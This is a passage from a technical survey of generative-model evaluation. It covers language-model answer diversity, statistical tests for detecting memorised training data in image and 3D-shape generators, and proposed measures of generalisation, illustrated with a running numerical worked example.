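In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers, and drew ten answers to each. They counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, and did not use distances between encoded texts. A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs made this judgement. The main text gives its agreement with people as 79% of test pairs, but the appendix gives 71%.

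They also combine diversity with quality in a utility score:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰) × Σᵢ p^(i−1) × uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is the quality of the ith answer from 1 to 10, as judged by another model, or 0 if it repeats an earlier answer. The factor p = 0.8 is the assumed probability that the user asks for another answer. Ten different perfect answers score 10, while one perfect answer repeated ten times scores 2.24.

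| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The small Llama model was the most diverse of the 20, but it had lower utility than GPT-4o because its answers were poor. When three large models were shown their earlier answers and repeatedly asked for a different one, their answers to 100 of the prompts were about as varied as those of eight human writers. The models could therefore produce varied answers, but rarely did so in independent attempts.

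Newer models still give very similar answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, eight times each, and counted exact matches. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked to pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. "Oak" was just as dominant when Parikh removed the one-word limit.

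High similarity is harder to interpret for longer answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025) described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because most pairs of answers to the same prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Their baseline was pairs of answers to different prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity, but neither study has a human baseline to show how much of it is unusual.

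Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and labelled what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, calculated from each comparison's share of the answers in the same way as the Vendi Score with a 1-or-0 kernel.

They then tried to increase variety on twelve topics by asking the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The effective rank of the encoded answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could be due to chance. Much of the added variety may therefore have been in the wording, although the labeller could not assign many of the new answers to any single idea.

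## Testing whether a model copies its training data

Copier only returns its training set, yet it does very well on most of the scores so far. To detect copying, an evaluator has to measure how close the generated samples are to the training examples, but closeness alone is weak evidence, because any new example has a near neighbour in the training set where the data are crowded. For example, Fresh contains 33, which is only 1 away from the training value 34, but Held-out, which no model produced, contains 35, which is just as close.

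The evaluator needs to measure distances to the training set from both the generated samples and real examples that the model never saw. If the model copies, the generated samples should be closer to the training set than the unseen examples are.

### Ranking distances against held-out data

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, made this comparison into a statistical test:

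1. Find the distance from every generated sample and every held-out example to its nearest training example. (For the generated samples, these are the distances that specificity averages.)
2. Divide the space into regions by running k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, on the training set.
3. Within each region, pair every generated sample with every held-out example. Let U be the number of pairs in which the generated sample is further from the training set.
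4. Convert U into a standardised score, z.
5. Average z over the regions, weighting each by its share of the held-out examples and leaving out regions with too few generated samples. The result is called C_T.

With m generated and n held-out examples in a region,

z = (U − mn/2) / √( mn(m + n + 1)/12 ).

This is the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the distances. A z near 0 means the generated samples are about as close to the training set as unseen real data. A strongly negative z suggests copying, and a strongly positive one means the samples are further from the training set than unseen real data, which Meehan and colleagues call underfitting. The formula needs more than 20 generated samples and more than 20 unseen real examples in a region.

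The worked example has only six held-out numbers, but it shows how the score behaves. In the table, all the numbers form one region and ties count as half, with no further correction for ties. The distances from Held-out to Train are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2.

| Set | Distances to Train | U (out of 36) | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh | 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 18 | 0 |
| Copier | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −2.88 |
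| Half | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 12 | −0.96 |
| Off-target | 7.59, 11, 11, 11, 11, 7.59 | 36 | 2.88 |

Copier's result is unlikely to be luck, because only one of the 924 ways to divide twelve distances into two sets of six gives the generated set the six shortest. Half's score of −0.96 is well within the range expected by chance, and the model behind it would score about 0 with many samples. The test doesn't detect that Half lacks the upper range, so Meehan and colleagues add a separate check that compares each region's share of generated samples with its share of held-out examples.

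"A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models" tested its statistic, C_T, on a generator that picks a training example and adds random noise to it, so less noise means more blatant copying. As the noise dropped below the best level, C_T fell sharply, while the Fréchet distance and precision and recall hardly changed. At the best level, C_T was close to zero on two-dimensional data, but on handwritten digits it wrongly indicated slight overfitting.

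### Copies that cancel out

The test divides the space into regions because a model can copy in one region and do badly in another. Suppose a model returns 0, 4, 8, 22, 23 and 24, where the first three values are copies and the last three lie in the empty gap. Over all six values, U is 18 and z is 0, so the model passes. Splitting the line at 19 reveals both problems, because z is −1.96 below the split and +1.96 above it. But C_T averages the two scores and is again 0, so evaluators need to check each region's score separately.

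Meehan's test can fail when copies and bad samples share a region. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a model of two crescent-shaped clusters that returns an exact training point 40% of the time and otherwise draws from a blurred version of the data. The test detected no copying, because the blurred samples lie further from the training set than real data does and offset the copies.

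Their alternative looks at one training example at a time. A generated sample is a copy of a training example x if it lies in some ball around x where

- the model puts at least λ times as much probability as the real distribution does, and
- the real distribution puts at most a small probability γ.

The evaluator chooses λ and γ, and the copy rate is the fraction of samples that are copies. In the worked example, the real distribution gives the interval from 3.9 to 4.1 a probability of 0.0125. Copier puts a sixth of its samples there, about 13 times the real proportion, so those samples count as copies with λ = 10. The copy rate is 40% for the model of the crescents and 0% for a perfect model.

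The method needs no held-out set, but it has to estimate how much of the real distribution's probability lies in a tiny ball that may contain only one training example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count the training examples in a larger ball and scale the result down, which works only if the real distribution is smooth at small scales. They also point out that the definition misses a model that passes its training photographs through a colour filter. Such a model is obviously copying, but its output is far from the originals in pixel values.

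### Judging samples one at a time

Authenticity, which Alaa and colleagues proposed alongside α-precision and β-recall, also needs no held-out data. For each generated sample, the evaluator finds the nearest training example, t, and t's nearest neighbour in the training set. The sample is authentic if it is further from t than that neighbour is. The score is the fraction of authentic samples.

The winning entry in a 2020 competition to generate intensive-care records added random noise to real records. When Alaa and colleagues rescored the 16 entries, the winner did well on precision and recall but was among the least authentic by this rule.

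The results in the worked example are less encouraging. Each value in Train is 4 away from its nearest neighbour in Train, and every value in Fresh, Half and Held-out is within 2 of a Train value. All three sets therefore have an authenticity of 0%, the same as Copier. Off-target, which contains nothing realistic, scores 100%.

Train's even spacing exaggerates the problem, but it doesn't go away with randomly scattered data. Let x be an unseen real example at distance r from its nearest training example t. The rule accuses x unless another training example lies within r of t. There are none within r of x, so such an example has to lie in the part of the ball around t that sticks out of the ball around x. If the data are spread evenly in that neighbourhood, the probability of an accusation is

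volume of one ball / volume covered by both balls,

which is 2/3 in one dimension and falls towards 1/2 as the number of dimensions grows. A perfect model would then have an authenticity of only 33% to 50%.

For one generator of COVID-19 patient records, Alaa and colleagues take an authenticity score of 0.4 to mean that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed. But records of patients the model never saw might well score about the same.

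*M3-Score*, published in September 2026, uses a similar rule and reports the missing control, which is the result for real images. The threshold is the median distance from a real reference image to its nearest neighbour among the other reference images. The memorisation rate is the fraction of tested images that are closer than the threshold to any reference image. For brain scans, the rate was 0.010 for images from a diffusion model and 0.478 for real scans of other patients.

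A rate near one half for real data follows from using the median as the threshold. It also makes a high rate ambiguous. When the researchers replaced half of the diffusion model's images with barely altered copies of real scans, the rate was 0.506, hardly more than for real scans that copied nothing. The model's own 0.010 does suggest that it rarely copied the reference scans, but it also means that its images are much further from real scans than real scans are from each other. The reference contained only 500 of the 38,781 training images, so copies of the others could have gone unnoticed. (The "held-out" scans had been in the diffusion model's training data too. They still work as a control here, because the rule compares them only with scans of other patients.)

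Research on diffusion models often uses a stricter rule, the nearest-neighbour distance ratio:

ratio = distance to the nearest training example / distance to the second nearest.

The usual cut-off is one third, and a sample with a value below it counts as a copy. If the data are evenly spread in d dimensions, the rule flags an unseen real example as a copy with probability (1/3)^d, which is one in three for d = 1 and about one in 59,000 for d = 10. In the worked example, it flags all of Copier's samples, half of Half's and none of Fresh's, although four of Fresh's values are exactly on the cut-off.

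The ratio misses copies of duplicated training data. If Train contained 34 twice, a generated 34.01 would be equally close to both copies, and its ratio would be 1. This matters because duplicates are among the examples that models copy most. Evaluators should remove duplicates from the training set before computing the ratio, or compare the nearest distance with the distance to a larger group of neighbours.

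### Features for recognising altered copies

All these rules depend on the choice of distance. Pixel distances miss a copy that the model has shifted or recoloured, so evaluators often use SSCD, an encoder made for copy detection. SSCD learns to give similar features to an image and edited versions of it, such as crops or recoloured copies, and different features to different images. The training of a general encoder like DINOv2 does less to separate a copy of one dog photograph from a new photograph of a similar dog. SSCD works only on images, and it can still miss edits unlike those in its training.

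The choice of encoder can reverse the test's result. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 50,000 pictures of 3D objects and applied Meehan's test without the regions. The z-score was −8.71 with SSCD features, which suggests copying, but +8.58 with DINOv2 features, which suggests underfitting. In the examples they show, the generated images were replicas of training images, so the SSCD result seems to be correct.

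Jiralerspong and colleagues computed C_T with DINOv2 features for the 23 image models they tested, and it was positive for all of them. Yet they found some near copies of training images in the output of every CIFAR-10 model they inspected. A positive C_T therefore can't rule out copying, especially if copies are a small part of the output.

### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed a score of their own, Feature Likelihood Divergence or FLD, that penalises copying through the likelihood of held-out data. It resembles the old Parzen window estimate, with one important change in the third step:

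1. Encode the training, held-out and generated sets, normally with DINOv2.
2. Centre a Gaussian bell curve on each generated sample, and treat the average of these curves as the model's distribution.
3. Choose a separate width for each curve so as to give the training examples the highest possible likelihood. If a sample is a copy, its curve becomes extremely narrow, because a narrow spike gives the copied example an enormous density.
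4. Compute the average log-likelihood of the held-out examples, and convert it into

FLD = −(100/d) × log-likelihood − C.

Here d is the number of features, and the constant C makes the score of a perfect model zero. Lower scores are better. All of Copier's curves would shrink to spikes on Train and leave almost no probability for Held-out, so its FLD would be very high.

FLD also rises when samples are unrealistic or miss part of the data. To isolate copying, the researchers compute FLD with the training set in place of the held-out set, then subtract the ordinary FLD. A negative difference means the generated samples fit the training examples better than unseen ones.

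They tested the gap on CIFAR-10 with samples from PFGM++, a relative of diffusion models. They applied a transformation, such as a blur or a crop, to all the samples and gradually replaced them with training images transformed in the same way. Only the FLD gap consistently detected the copies under every transformation, although the effect was weaker for large transformations. C_T missed the copies under the largest transformations and needed many copies to respond. Authenticity moved in the right direction but never flagged the set as overfitted.

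The gap is harder to interpret for trained models. The model with the best FLD also had the most negative gap on both CIFAR-10 (PFGM++, −0.35) and ImageNet (DiT-XL/2, −0.99). Models that produce better samples may also copy more, but step 3 fits the curves to the training examples, so even a perfect model could have a somewhat negative gap. Computing the gap for unused real examples would show how much of a model's negative gap comes from this fitting.

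Evaluators can also use the fitted curves to find individual copies. They rank the generated samples by the highest density that each sample's curve gives to any training example, then inspect the top of the list. For PFGM++ and StyleGAN-XL, near copies still appeared 1% of the way down the list. One car that occurs several times in CIFAR-10's training set was especially common among the copies.

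### What the scores responded to in 2023

In the same 2023 project as their human study of realism, Stein and colleagues compared the automatic scores with copies found by a direct search. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models and looked for training images with nearly the same pixels. For each generated image, they measured the distance to the nearest training image and adjusted it for how close other training images were. They used 50 neighbours for this adjustment on most collections but 3 on ImageNet, where they searched within each class.

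On CIFAR-10, the more capable models tended to copy more. The search found no conclusive pixel copies on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. Less than 0.5% of the images from DiT-XL/2 closely matched a training image in content but not in pixels, and the researchers doubted some of these matches because the training images in those classes were nearly alike. They did not search for images assembled from parts of several training images. These results are for models from 2023, and the researchers recommended continued monitoring as models became more powerful.

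They then tested authenticity, C_T and a count of overfitted curves from FLD. All three worked under ideal conditions, when a model reconstructed its training faces more and more accurately. On the actual CIFAR-10 models, C_T roughly followed the trend in the measured share of copies with most encoders, but the other two did so inconsistently.

A control experiment by Stein and colleagues gave stronger evidence against C_T and authenticity as measures of copying. They replaced the training set with test images, which the models could not have copied, and recomputed both scores. (They could not test the FLD count this way because it does not use the training set in their setup.) If the two scores measured copying, the differences between models should have largely disappeared, but the results closely followed the original ones. They suspect that C_T mainly responds to lost variety and authenticity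 to fidelity.

The high-dimensional spheres from the discussion of precision show how this can happen. A model whose samples lie on a much smaller sphere than the real data has lost much of the data's variety. All its samples are closer to the training set than unseen real data are, so z is as negative as it can be, even though none of the samples is a copy. If the generated sphere is slightly larger than the real one, z is as positive as it can be. Such samples can hide copies elsewhere in the output.

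This casts doubt on one of Meehan and colleagues' own findings, that BigGAN put too much probability near its training images. They applied the test to its images of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners, and C_T stayed below zero until they had almost switched off truncation. But truncation reduces variety by design, so the result is weak evidence of copying. They also had only 50 held-out images per class, which limited them to at most three regions.

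Stein and colleagues suggested swapping the roles of the training set and the generated set in C_T, to test whether training examples are closer to the generated samples than held-out examples are. If the model only lacks variety, both kinds of real example are affected equally. This version did better than the original but still did not track the share of copies well. They recommended searching for copies directly, although this takes a lot of work and needs tuning for each data set.

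### Copying in generators of 3D shapes

Pu and colleagues tried Meehan's test again in 2025, with two precautions. They first looked for a distance that reliably detects copied shapes, and they compared z only between models of similar quality.

To choose the distance, the researchers took 133 generated chairs, cars, aeroplanes and tables and checked by eye whether each of seven methods retrieved a nearly identical training shape. Light Field Distance, a 2003 method that compares an object's silhouettes from ten viewpoints, did best. It beat DINOv2 and SSCD, which the researchers applied to rendered pictures of the shapes.

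Quality was measured by the Fréchet distance to held-out shapes. A toy comparison shows why z is also needed. The training and test points came from a two-dimensional Gaussian. One generated set consisted of samples close to the training points, and the other consisted of new points from the same Gaussian. Their Fréchet distances to the training set were almost equal, at 0.11 and 0.10, but z was −3.74 for the copies and −0.04 for the new points.

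They then compared existing chair generators, using 100 generated and 100 held-out shapes for each. Because z depends on the two sample sizes, m and n, the last column converts it into the share of pairs, each with one generated and one held-out chair, in which the generated chair is further from the training set. This share is 0.5 + z√((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). Unseen real chairs would average 50%.

| Generator | z | Generated chair further away |
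| --- | --- | --- |
| LAS-Diffusion, no class label | −7.02 | 21% |
| LAS-Diffusion, with class label | −4.93 | 30% |
| Wavelet Generation | −1.35 | 44% |
| 3DShape2VecSet | 4.56 | 69% |
| Michelangelo | 9.25 | 88% |

The first and third models were trained only on chairs, and many of their outputs were near replicas of training chairs. The last two were trained on a collection of many kinds of object and produced visibly new chairs. Their high values don't prove that they generalise, since poor chairs would also be far from the training set. Pu and colleagues assumed good quality here without measuring it. Newer models had z values between −2.19 and 1.07 when measured against their whole training sets.

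To find out what causes copying, Pu and colleagues trained their own diffusion models, usually on 50,000 objects with text descriptions, and scored 2,500 shapes from each. Copying increased with

- a larger model or a smaller training set;
- training beyond 200,000 steps, when quality on new prompts had stopped improving;
- more detailed prompts, with paragraphs causing more copying than short phrases;
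- more classes of object in a training set of the same size.

The last result contradicts an earlier study of CIFAR-10, in which more variety reduced copying. Pu and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used at most 2,000 images. When the total number of images is fixed, adding classes also leaves fewer examples of each.

Guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt, increased copying most at a moderate value of 3. At that value, the model nearly reproduced the training lamp when given the prompt "table lamp with conical lampshade and cylindrical base". At higher values, it exaggerated parts of the description, such as the base, and the result looked less like the original. Strong guidance therefore reduced copying partly because the model followed the prompt less faithfully.

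Describing each shape with more internal vectors reduced copying without harming quality, and so did rotating each training object by a random multiple of 90 degrees. Rotation moved z from −3.12 to −1.66 but required 350,000 training steps instead of 200,000. In terms of pairs, the change was from 47.5% to 48.6%. With 2,500 samples the test can detect very slight differences, so the benefit of rotation is smaller than the change in z makes it look.

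The same study found more copying of images than of shapes. Given a training prompt, the image model's output was closest to the picture paired with that prompt 68% of the time, measured by SSCD. The shape model's figure was 46%, measured by Light Field Distance. The two distances aren't directly comparable, but the shape model also had the lower rate when both models were scored with SSCD or both with DINOv2. This is probably because a single view of an object contains less information than its full shape, so the view is easier to memorise. Both percentages come from training prompts, which make copying more likely. Pu and colleagues warn that such prompts can lower z even for a model that generalises.

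## Measuring whether a model generalises

Off-target copies nothing and has a Fréchet distance of zero to Train, yet none of its values could occur in the real data. A model can therefore pass a copying test and have a perfect Fréchet distance without generalising.

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) count a diffusion model as generalising only if it combines novelty with fidelity. They treat matching the real distribution as part of fidelity.

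### Beating the training set

Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, propose a minimum standard. Score the training set as if a model had generated it, and require the model to do better:

D(real, model) < D(real, training set).

In practice, a held-out set stands in for the real distribution. Whether any model can meet this standard depends on the distance D, for the following reason:

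1. Suppose that m generated samples are always enough to estimate D with an error below ε.
2. Draw m² samples from a good model and store them. A second model returns stored samples at random.
3. If the evaluator draws m samples from the second model, there is a good chance (about 61% for large m) that none of them repeats. They then look exactly like m samples from the good model.
4. The estimate can't tell the two models apart, so their true distances differ by less than 2ε.

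CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the square root of 50,000 is about 224. If a distance needs only 224 samples to estimate, the training set therefore gets a nearly perfect score, and a model can't score meaningfully better. A useful benchmark needs a distance that takes many more generated samples to estimate.

Producing more samples can improve a model's generalisation distance. With Held-out as the reference, Copier scores 1.33 however many samples it produces. The model behind Fresh also scores 1.33 with six samples, but about 0.01 with 600. But the distance doesn't penalise unrealistic samples, so a model that scattered 600 numbers evenly between −10 and 50 would also score better than the training set, at about 0.05.

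Gulrajani and colleagues instead use neural network divergences, an existing family of scores. The evaluator trains a network, called the critic, to give high values to real examples and low values to generated ones. In its simplest form, the divergence is the largest gap that the critic can achieve:

D = max over critics f of [ average f(real) − average f(generated) ].

This resembles the classifier test, except that the score is the critic's training objective rather than its accuracy on separate examples. The critic can therefore improve its score by memorising individual images. If a model keeps returning the same 50,000 images, a large critic learns to recognise them and the gap widens. It can't memorise the output of a model that always produces new images. In the experiments, the critic was a convolutional network (CNN) trained on 25 million generated images.

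| Score on CIFAR-10 | GAN | Training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID to test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| CNN divergence to test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

The GAN scores better only under the CNN divergence. Gulrajani and colleagues also counted how many training images a program would have to store to beat a GAN trained on small ImageNet pictures. It would need 32 under the Inception Score, 1,024 under FID, and more than a million under the CNN divergence. The last figure fell to 32,768 when the critic had a quarter as many channels per layer.

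The GAN's win is less convincing because GANs are trained against a network much like the critic. Two other models, PixelCNN++ and a variational autoencoder, scored 16.17 and 18.11, worse than the training set. They may generalise less well, or the critic may be biased towards GANs. The score also depends on the critic's design and training, so results are comparable only if everyone uses the same code.

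A large critic can memorise the test images as well, which biases the score. Gulrajani and colleagues checked the effect of this bias by scoring 64 GANs against 10,000 test images and again against 1.29 million. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, so the bias did not change the ranking much.

### When noise passes for variety

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) state in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* that a generalisation metric should, on average, give a larger set of real examples a better score than a smaller one. Their reason is that a model that can produce more of the distribution is better.

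One test of a neural network divergence on MNIST used a program that picks a stored digit and adds random noise. With strong noise, a program that stored only 1,000 digits scored far better than 60,000 clean digits. The critic network never received the same noisy image twice, so it couldn't memorise the stored digits. Noisy programs with 10,000 and 60,000 stored digits got the same score. Without noise, the score improved as the number of digits grew, but it was levelling off by 60,000.

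These results come from a small, fully connected critic, so they don't carry over directly to the CNN divergence, which could tell far larger sets apart. Still, every critic has a limit beyond which more variety doesn't improve a model's score.

Thanh-Tung and Tran solve this by generating a fixed set of 60,000 images and training the critic only on those. Noise then worsens the score, as it should. However, 60,000 images are too few to show much about whether the model could produce many times that number. Actual GANs scored similarly whether the critic was trained on a fixed set or on unlimited images, which suggests that their output contains much less of this noise than the test program's output did.

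They also propose a score for models that turn a random input into an image. The evaluator moves steadily from one input to another and records the top speed at which the output changes. A model that has memorised its training set stays near one stored image and then jumps to the next, so its top speed is high. The score adds the average top speed to a weighted divergence from the training set, but the researchers have no method for choosing the weight. They also assume that a path through realistic examples connects any two of them. The worked example has no such path, and a good model whose output varies continuously with its input would have to cross the gap between 8 and 30 quickly.

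### What a finite test set can decide

More generated samples cost only computing time, but real examples are limited. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, study which distances can still identify the better of two models. They assume that the evaluator knows both models' probabilities exactly and lacks only the real distribution. Even then, the answer depends on the distance:

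| Distance | What enough real examples guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| Largest difference over a limited family of bounded tests | the better model, up to any chosen error |
| Largest difference over all yes-or-no tests (total variation) | a model at most about 3 times as far away as the other |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Rényi divergences | nothing |

A bounded test gives each example a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a computer program that works and 0 for one that doesn't. The distance is the largest difference, over all the tests in the family, between the average value for real data and the average value for the model. A family of yes-or-no tests is limited in the required sense if, for some number n, its tests can't label any set of n examples in every possible way. The factor of 3 in the second row is the best possible.

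Rare events are what defeats the KL divergence. Suppose that two models agree about one very common outcome and disagree about two rare ones. Model A gives the first rare outcome a probability of one in a million and the second practically none, while model B does the reverse. One of the models is exactly right. A test set of 10,000 examples will contain neither rare outcome 99% of the time, so it can't show which. The KL divergence of the right model is zero, and that of the wrong one is about

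ηM,

where η is one in a million and e^(−M) is the factor by which the wrong model underestimates the rare outcome. M can be as large as one likes, and so can the divergence. Rényi divergences, a related family that gives large underestimates even more weight, fail on the same example. Total variation does not, because the two models differ by only about one in a million, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters.

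The likelihood of held-out data has the same weakness. It heavily penalises a model for dropping a mode only if the held-out set contains an example from that mode. The proof shows that no method works for every pair of models, but it doesn't show that likelihood usually ranks real models wrongly.

Capping the penalty isn't a complete solution either. Aiyer and colleagues examine the coverage profile, which is the probability of drawing a real example that the model produces at least N times too rarely. A model can be so close to the threshold N that a change in the real distribution too small to detect with any given test set changes whether the model passes or fails.

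### Training two models on separate data

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, measured something that doesn't require the real distribution, namely how much a diffusion model depends on its particular training examples:

1. Remove duplicates and take two sets of images with no image in common.
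2. Train the same network separately on each set.
3. Give both models the same random noise and let each turn it into an image.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two images, and between each image and the most similar one in its own training set.

With up to 100 face photographs in each set, both models reproduced their training images. With 1,000, the output resembled distorted training faces. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled their training images.

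Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as independence from the particular training examples, and acknowledge that this definition doesn't cover whether the models are right. Two models trained on different examples would agree perfectly if both always returned the same wrong output. The test also suits only certain kinds of model. Two GANs, for example, can learn the same distribution and still turn the same noise into different images.

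Many diffusion models add fresh noise at every step, and this noise matters more than the noise they start from. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.91 when the models shared the added noise and 0.02 when they didn't. Changing only the starting noise made little difference. Evaluators therefore have to reuse the whole noise sequence across models, or good models will fail the test.

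The same researchers trained two models on 500 butterfly pictures each, and the models' outputs were again very similar. Both models handled heavy noise poorly, so their outputs may be similar partly because of what both failed to learn. Whatever the cause, similar outputs alone are weak evidence that a model generalises.

Much of the agreement may come from the two training sets having similar means and covariances. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, replaced the networks with a formula that uses only the mean and covariance of each training set. Given the same noise, the formula produced nearly identical images for two separate sets of 30,000 faces, and these images resembled the networks' output. When the researchers split the data so that the means or variances differed, the networks agreed much less.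 The two-model test therefore partly measures the same statistics as the Fréchet distance, and the formula's output is a useful baseline to report with the test results.

Comparing two models on images generated from pure noise can also hide disagreement about detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) instead adds a little noise to an existing image and has both models remove it. Two models trained on 100,000 faces each gave different results at low noise levels, even though that many faces is enough for them to agree when they start from pure noise.

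The test can still reveal dependence on the training data that copying tests miss. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) tracked 15 models as each trained on 1,024 small grey face images. The models' outputs first became more alike, then began to diverge while their error on test images was still falling. By the time this error was lowest, some generated faces already had features of their nearest training faces, but the nearest-neighbour distance ratio flagged fewer than one sample in a thousand.

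To find out whether a model is also right, the evaluator needs a correct answer to compare it with. One exists in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, start two models p and q from the same noise, add none along the way, and compute

PFD(p, q) = √( average of ‖ψ(image from p) − ψ(image from q)‖² ),

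where ψ is an encoder such as SSCD. The distance from the small model to the large one is the generalisation error. The distance to a model that knows only the training examples is the memorisation error. Noise would have a large generalisation error. But the method treats the large model's own mistakes as correct.

### When a rule can check validity

For some data, a rule decides whether an example is valid. An investment portfolio might have to contain exactly ten assets, for instance. Gili, Mauri and Perdomo-Ortiz (2023), in *Generalization Metrics for Practical Quantum Advantage in Generative Models*, use such rules to measure generalisation without an encoder or a distance. They call the production of unseen samples "pre-generalisation", since the samples may still be noise, and define four fractions:

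- exploration E = unseen samples / all samples;
- fidelity F = valid unseen samples / unseen samples;
- rate R = valid unseen samples / all samples, which equals E × F;
- coverage C = different valid unseen samples / all valid examples outside the training set.

(Their fidelity and coverage are narrower than the general terms, and C is not the coverage score.)

To apply them to the worked example, suppose the only valid values are the multiples of 0.5 in the two ranges. There are 34 such values, and Train contains 6 of them, which leaves 28 to find.

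| Set | E | F | R | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Copier | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Off-target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fractions show why Copier and Off-target both fail. Half matches Fresh only because six samples can cover at most 6 of the 28 values. With many samples, Fresh's model would approach a coverage of 1, while Half's would stop at 0.5. Gili and colleagues therefore compare models using the same number of samples.

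They applied the method to a portfolio problem, comparing GANs with tensor networks, which use mathematics from quantum physics but run on ordinary computers. The tensor networks produced up to 68 times as many distinct, valid, unseen samples as the GANs.

None of the four fractions measures how often each valid example appears, so an example counts the same towards coverage whether it appears once or a thousand times. This is acceptable here because the framework treats all valid examples as equally likely. If some are more valuable than others, the researchers also report a cost, such as the average cost of the best 5% of valid unseen samples. A larger restriction is that the framework needs a rule for deciding which samples are valid. No rule can do this for photographs of faces, and a loose rule would accept nonsense.

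### Transport Novelty Distance

In materials science, a generated crystal should resemble known crystals without repeating one. Hagemann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Transport Novelty Distance*, combine the two aims in one score, where lower is better:

1. Encode the training and generated crystals with a network that gives the same features to rotated, shifted or repeated versions of one crystal.
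2. Pair each generated crystal with a training crystal so that the total distance is as small as possible. (If the sets differ in size, a crystal can be split between partners.)
3. Convert the distance x of each pair into a penalty, and average the penalties:

penalty = M(τ − x) if x < τ, and x − τ otherwise.

Pairs closer than τ count as too similar, and M sets how severely they are penalised. For τ, the researchers choose the single distance that best reproduces the one-third ratio rule. For M, they split the training set in two, pair the halves, and divide the number of pairs further apart than τ by the number of closer pairs.

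With τ = 1 and M = 5, chosen arbitrarily, pairing the worked example's values in order gives these scores against Train:

| Set | Transport Novelty Distance |
| --- | --- |
| Held-out | 0.33 |
| Fresh | 0.33 |
| Copier | 5 |
| Off-target | 10.2 |
| Half | 15 |

The score ranks the good model first without using held-out data. However, the ranking depends on M, because Copier's score is always τ × M. With M below one third, Copier would rank above Fresh. A model can also score well just by keeping its outputs the right distance from the training data. If Copier added 1 to every value, it would return 1, 5, 9, 31, 35 and 39 and get a perfect score of 0, although 9 and 39 can't occur in the real data. Hagemann and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise against training models on the score.

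The researchers tested the idea on 2,000 training points spread around a circle, using a model with adjustable smoothing. With almost no smoothing, the model reproduces the training points, and with too much, its samples no longer follow the circle closely. The score was high at both extremes and lowest in between. The Wasserstein distance to 1,000 unseen points was also lowest in between, but it penalised copying much less. The new score needed only the training points, though they note that it also needs well-tuned settings.

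On real crystals, the score rose almost linearly as training structures replaced unseen ones. Adding a little noise to the atoms' positions slightly improved the score because fewer pairs were closer than τ, but stronger noise made it worse.

ADiT scored best of six published generators, even better than the real unseen crystals. Hagemann and colleagues suspect that it produces near copies that mostly escape the penalty. They also warn that the encoder may not capture whether a crystal is stable, so the ranking doesn't show which generator finds usable materials.

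### No agreed definition

Marion and Wu argued in May 2026 that research on diffusion models still lacks a formal definition of generalisation and adequate scores for it. They trained models on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, long enough for copying to begin. Throughout training, the models' FID to the training images stayed almost equal to their FID to test images, because the two sets of real images are close to each other and any model is about equally far from both. The gap between training and test results, which reveals overfitting in a classifier, therefore did not reveal the copying. The models' denoising error on test images did, but it is a poor measure of how good the images look.

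This criticism applies to the distances they tracked, FID and a version of the Wasserstein distance. Jiralerspong and colleagues' FLD gap also compares training with held-out data, and it did detect copies the researchers had planted.

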